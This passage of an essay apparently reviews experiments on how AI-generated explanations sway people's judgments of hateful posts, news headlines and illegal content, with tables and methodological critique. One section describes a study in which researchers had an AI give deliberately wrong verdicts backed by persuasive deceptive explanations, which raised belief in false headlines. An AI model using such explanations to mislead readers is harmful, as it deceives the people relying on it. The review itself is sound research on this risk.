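Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, ran the first large experiment on how such explanations affect people's judgments of hate speech. They took 100 tweets from HateXplain, each labelled by three annotators. All three annotators had labelled 25 of the tweets hateful, two had labelled another 25 hateful, one had labelled another 25 hateful, and none had labelled the last 25 hateful, so half the tweets were hateful by majority label and half were not.

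The researchers then had GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, write one explanation of why each tweet was hateful and another of why it wasn't. The model also wrote longer, step-by-step versions of both, and a note on the tweet's context that didn't say whether it was hateful. 2,400 people in the United States rated how hateful the tweets were, from 1 to 5, with three people rating each combination of tweet and explanation.

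The table shows the average ratings. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the ratings of people who saw no explanation.

| Explanation | Harmless tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short argument for "hateful" | 3.64* | 3.94 |
| Short argument for "not hateful" | 2.73* | 3.57* |
| Both short arguments | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step-by-step argument for "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39* |
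| Step-by-step argument for "not hateful" | 2.69* | 3.81 |
| Both step-by-step arguments | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Context only | 2.82* | 4.05 |

On harmless tweets, the short arguments moved people about as far in the wrong direction as in the right one. A false accusation raised the rating by 0.48 points, and a correct defence lowered it by 0.43. On hateful tweets, a false defence lowered the rating by 0.39, while a correct accusation made no difference.

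The step-by-step arguments did better. They moved ratings by 0.43 to 0.47 points when they supported the right verdict, but the shifts were small and not significant when they supported the wrong one. An explanation should convince people only when it is right, so this is the pattern we would want. One possible reason for it is that a bad argument is easier to spot when every step is written out. Wang and colleagues didn't directly test whether the effects of arguments for right and wrong verdicts differed, so the pattern needs confirming.

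Readers also rated short explanations that wrongly called a harmless tweet harmful as more persuasive than short ones that correctly defended it (3.37 against 3.03), and as more logically sound (3.49 against 3.14). Wang and colleagues suggest this is because some of the harmless tweets contain slurs, which makes them hard to defend. Satire that quotes a bigot is hard to defend for the same reason.

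In one mildly sarcastic tweet, the author suggests that somebody should "maybe ban the nazis" before worrying about the author's own tweets. Without an explanation, three people rated it 2, 2 and 4. GPT-3's argument for labeling it "hateful" was that it downplays how serious Nazi ideology is, which is the opposite of the author's point. The three people who read this argument rated the tweet 4, 1 and 4, so the majority changed from harmless to hateful.

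That change also illustrates a weakness in the study's best-known figure. Wang and colleagues report that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. They compared the majority label from three people who saw an explanation with the majority label from three different people who didn't. Like the small national panels that judged memes, two groups of this size would often disagree by chance. On a tweet that 70% of people would call hateful, their majorities would differ 34% of the time. Comparing two groups without explanations would have shown how much of the 20% was due to chance. Wang and colleagues also seem to count any change of label as a mistake, even if the new label is correct. The average ratings are much better evidence that explanations influenced people.

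The raters weren't moderators and had only a short definition to apply. They may also have been right to doubt some of the labels, since one of the three original annotators had seen hate in half of the "harmless" tweets. More importantly, the model was instructed which verdict to support. A classifier that was right nine times out of ten would mostly produce arguments for the right verdict, and short explanations might then do more good than harm.

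*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of an explanation from that of a bare verdict. In the study, 1,192 people in the United States each rated either 20 news headlines or 20 trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system labeled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half of these verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected.

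A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A deceptive explanation increased these effects by a bit less than half, adding 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively, so most of the damage came from the verdict.

The study's title makes a stronger claim, that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones. Danry and colleagues hadn't preregistered that comparison, and a simpler reason for the result is that they measured how far people's ratings moved, and honest explanations often left less room for movement. Somebody who correctly rates a false headline at 2 can go down by only one point but up by three.

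People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation didn't logically support its conclusion. But weak reasoning had no significant effect on belief in true headlines, and people who did well on a short test of careful thinking weren't significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

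The trivia items also need some caution. One of the paper's examples treats the claim that a plane's black box is black as true. Flight recorders are usually orange, so the example's "deceptive" explanation, which gives the colour as bright orange, is correct.

### Arguments on both sides

When Wang and colleagues showed both short arguments together, average ratings barely changed (3.14 against 3.16 on harmless tweets). The two arguments seem to have cancelled each other out, which avoids the harm of a one-sided argument but doesn't help anyone judge the tweet better. Individual ratings can also change in both directions without changing the average, and the researchers still found many changed labels.

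The step-by-step pairs produced fewer changed labels, but they averaged 173 words, long enough that 69 of 300 people didn't scroll to the end. The number of changed labels fell further when the researchers excluded those people, possibly because people who read everything were also more careful in general.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested showing AI arguments on both sides to users who report illegal posts. Under the Digital Services Act, these users should give reasons, which is hard for anyone who doesn't know the law. In the study, 450 people in Germany used a mock social network with 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose which provision of German law each illegal post broke. A third worked alone, a third saw one provision suggested by the AI with a short reason, and the rest saw AI arguments for and against several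 provisions. In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

People given a single suggestion followed it much more often when it was wrong. People given the other version did far better, even though the researchers had biased it towards the same mistake by giving the wrong provision stronger arguments than its rivals.

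Which version is better depends on how often the AI is wrong. If we take the accuracy figures at face value, people answer correctly more often with the arguments for and against once the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. Below that, they are slightly more accurate with the single suggestion, and quicker. The threshold is uncertain because the difference in accuracy when the AI was right (86.7% with the single suggestion, 82.0% with the arguments) could be due to chance.

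Arguments on both sides helped most when the wrong suggestion was legally close to the right one, and less when the wrong suggestion was irrelevant. This is encouraging for sarcasm, where the wrong reading is often plausible. But the illegal posts in the study were explicit. One called foreigners parasites, and another offered prescription drugs for sale.

Choosing the right provision didn't lead people to write better reasons. Two coders rated the written reasons on four scales and found no reliable difference between the three groups. According to the paper's abstract, a single suggestion can make people's reasons worse than if they worked alone, but the results don't support this. Better legal choices didn't make people more lenient either. When the AI suggested too broad a provision, 92% of those who saw both sides chose a severe penalty such as removal, compared with 82% of those who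 saw one suggestion, but the difference wasn't significant. The main accuracy results compare only the two kinds of AI help, so they don't establish that either is better than none.

### Pointing to evidence

Professional moderators may react differently from survey participants because they know the rules well. Calabrese and colleagues tested this with 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat, who each judged 2,400 English text posts in three sets of 800. One set had no explanations, and another included a general description of the rule each post supposedly broke. In the third, tags marked the words that identified a target and the words that attacked it. For "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

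The general descriptions made no difference to speed. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the roughly 18 seconds each post took, which would let a moderator judge about 16 more posts an hour. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. In the survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags, and 60% said they had used them consistently. Only 8% said they had paid consistent attention to the general descriptions.

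The study also included errors. In each set, 10% of the posts broke no rule, and another 10% broke a rule but came with the wrong explanation. The moderators were no less accurate on these posts when they saw explanations. This is the best evidence that experienced reviewers can use explanations without being misled, but the conditions were favourable. The explanations came from human annotations, because the best available model for this kind of tagging had an F1 of only 53%. A moderator who sees a wrong explanation half the time may start ignoring explanations, or may get used to accepting bad ones.

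Tags are also least suited to sarcasm. The spoons post names a target but has no openly hostile words to tag. A useful explanation would have to spell out the accusation of theft, so the moderator would again be reading an argument.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, tried to give people only evidence that an earlier judgment had missed. They trained a small language model to produce hints and rewarded it according to how much each hint would help an ideal decision-maker:

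value of a hint = best possible accuracy with the hint and the earlier judgment − best possible accuracy with the earlier judgment alone

A hint that repeats what the earlier judgment already implies therefore has no value, even if it is true and well written. The model also received no credit for naming a feature that the text didn't contain, although this check relied on another language model.

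In a preregistered experiment, 232 people in the United States judged whether a chatbot's last reply in a conversation was toxic. Each person saw an earlier judgment from one group of annotators and tried four kinds of help, with seven conversations for each kind. The hints named a pattern, such as promoting violence, and gave a short excerpt and a one-sentence explanation.

| Additional help | Accuracy |
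|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Hints trained to add missing evidence | 60.9% |
| General patterns that another system found | 48.0% |
| An AI verdict without a reason | 48.2% |

The trained hints raised accuracy by 11 points, though the benefit varied a lot from person to person. The bare AI verdict didn't help, even though it came from a model that was more accurate than the participants. The general patterns were also readable descriptions of the text, so the comparison with them suggests that the hints helped because they gave evidence chosen to fill a gap, not just because they gave people something to read.

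The 60.9% accuracy is puzzling, though, because the earlier judgment was right about 85% of the time in the wider test set, so anyone who copied it should have done much better. The conversations may have included an unusual number on which the earlier judgment was wrong. If so, the results don't show how well the hints would work on ordinary conversations. An answer also counted as right when it matched the majority of all annotators, so the hints could have helped people predict majority opinion without helping them recognise harm. Where the majority shares a prejudice, predicting its opinion more accurately would not be an improvement.

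### Effects on the moderators themselves

Explanations can affect readers in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) had 283 online workers, roughly half of them Asian, read 12 English tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate during the Covid-19 pandemic. Only six of the tweets were hateful. One group of participants saw no explanation. A second group saw each tweet with highlights on the words that had most influenced the classifier. A third saw a counterfactual, a slightly edited version of the tweet that the classifier would no longer flag.

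Before and after the task, participants rated how strongly they felt six negative emotions. Their combined score rose by 3.4 points without explanations and by 1.7 with highlighting. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlighting lets people concentrate on a few words without taking in the whole insult.

Among people who saw the counterfactuals, the score rose by 4.1 points for Asian participants and 1.7 for the others. The Asian participants also finished faster, in 257 seconds on average against 349. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this gives platforms a financial incentive to send attacks on a group to moderators from that group, who would find the work more upsetting. The same problem complicates any plan to rely on members of the targeted group because they understand a post better.

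These results are tentative. Five measures, three conditions and two groups allow around 30 comparisons, and one or two would probably pass the usual significance threshold by chance. The p-values range from 0.012 to 0.045. The researchers also wrote the counterfactuals by hand, because those from language models were too poor to use.

Their finding on accuracy is even less reliable. They report that people were significantly more accurate with highlighting than with counterfactuals, but the published averages are 47.6% and 46.5%. Given the published spread of scores, a difference that small wouldn't be significant in a study of this size, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Both averages are also below the 50% people would have scored by calling every tweet hateful.

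### Why some explanations help and others mislead

The experiments that found the most harm made the AI wrong about half the time. These experiments used one-sided arguments about tweets, deceptive verdicts on headlines and single suggestions about German law. Snapchat's moderators saw a false accusation on only a tenth of their posts. The error rate matters because a persuasive explanation can improve average accuracy just by getting people to agree with a model that is usually right.

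In this invented example, a reviewer who sees no explanations upholds 70% of correct flags and 40% of wrong ones. With persuasive explanations, the reviewer upholds 90% of correct flags and 80% of wrong ones. The table shows the results for 100 flagged posts.

| | 80 correct flags, no explanation | 80 correct flags, persuasive explanation | 50 correct flags, no explanation | 50 correct flags, persuasive explanation |
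|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts removed | 56 | 72 | 35 | 45 |
| Harmless posts removed | 8 | 16 | 20 | 40 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 76 | 65 | 55 |

With the more accurate model, the reviewer makes eight more correct decisions but removes twice as many harmless posts. This would count as an improvement in a study that reported only accuracy, but the people whose jokes were removed would be worse off, and a reviewer who upholds 80% of wrong flags isn't much of a safeguard. With the less accurate model, even the reviewer's accuracy falls.

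Sarcasm is closer to the second case. In the *SarcasTraps* experiment, only 57% of GPT-4.1's flags on sarcastic entries were correct, and that share would be far lower on ordinary traffic. An explanation that mainly makes reviewers agree with the model would do the most damage where so many flags are wrong. Researchers should therefore report separately how often people accept right verdicts and how often they accept wrong ones, as Sekwenz and colleagues did.

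The experiments also differ in what readers could check. A moderator who sees a tag on "are parasites" can judge from the words whether the tag makes sense. In one of the deceptive explanations that Danry and colleagues used, an organisation had announced a bus tour, and readers couldn't check that claim against the headline. Explanations of sarcasm are somewhere in between, because the reviewer can see whether the spoons post mentions Methodists, but not whether its author was mocking a landlord. If a model confidently invents a hidden insult, the post may contain nothing that contradicts it.

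None of these six experiments used memes, and none separated ironic posts from sincere ones. Three used participants from the United States, and one used participants from Germany. Calabrese and colleagues collected no personal information about their moderators, and Nguyen and colleagues compared Asian with non-Asian participants, not people in different countries. No result applies specifically to reviewers outside the West. They may know a joke's background well enough to reject a bad explanation, or they may find an American model's explanation of a local joke harder to challenge.

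A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could have Turkish moderators judge the entries in *SarcasTraps* with no explanation, with one argument or with arguments on both sides, and count how often the moderators upheld correct and incorrect flags. Another group could record a verdict before seeing the explanation. If that made people better at rejecting incorrect flags, platforms could have appeal reviewers read the user's account of the joke before the model's explanation.
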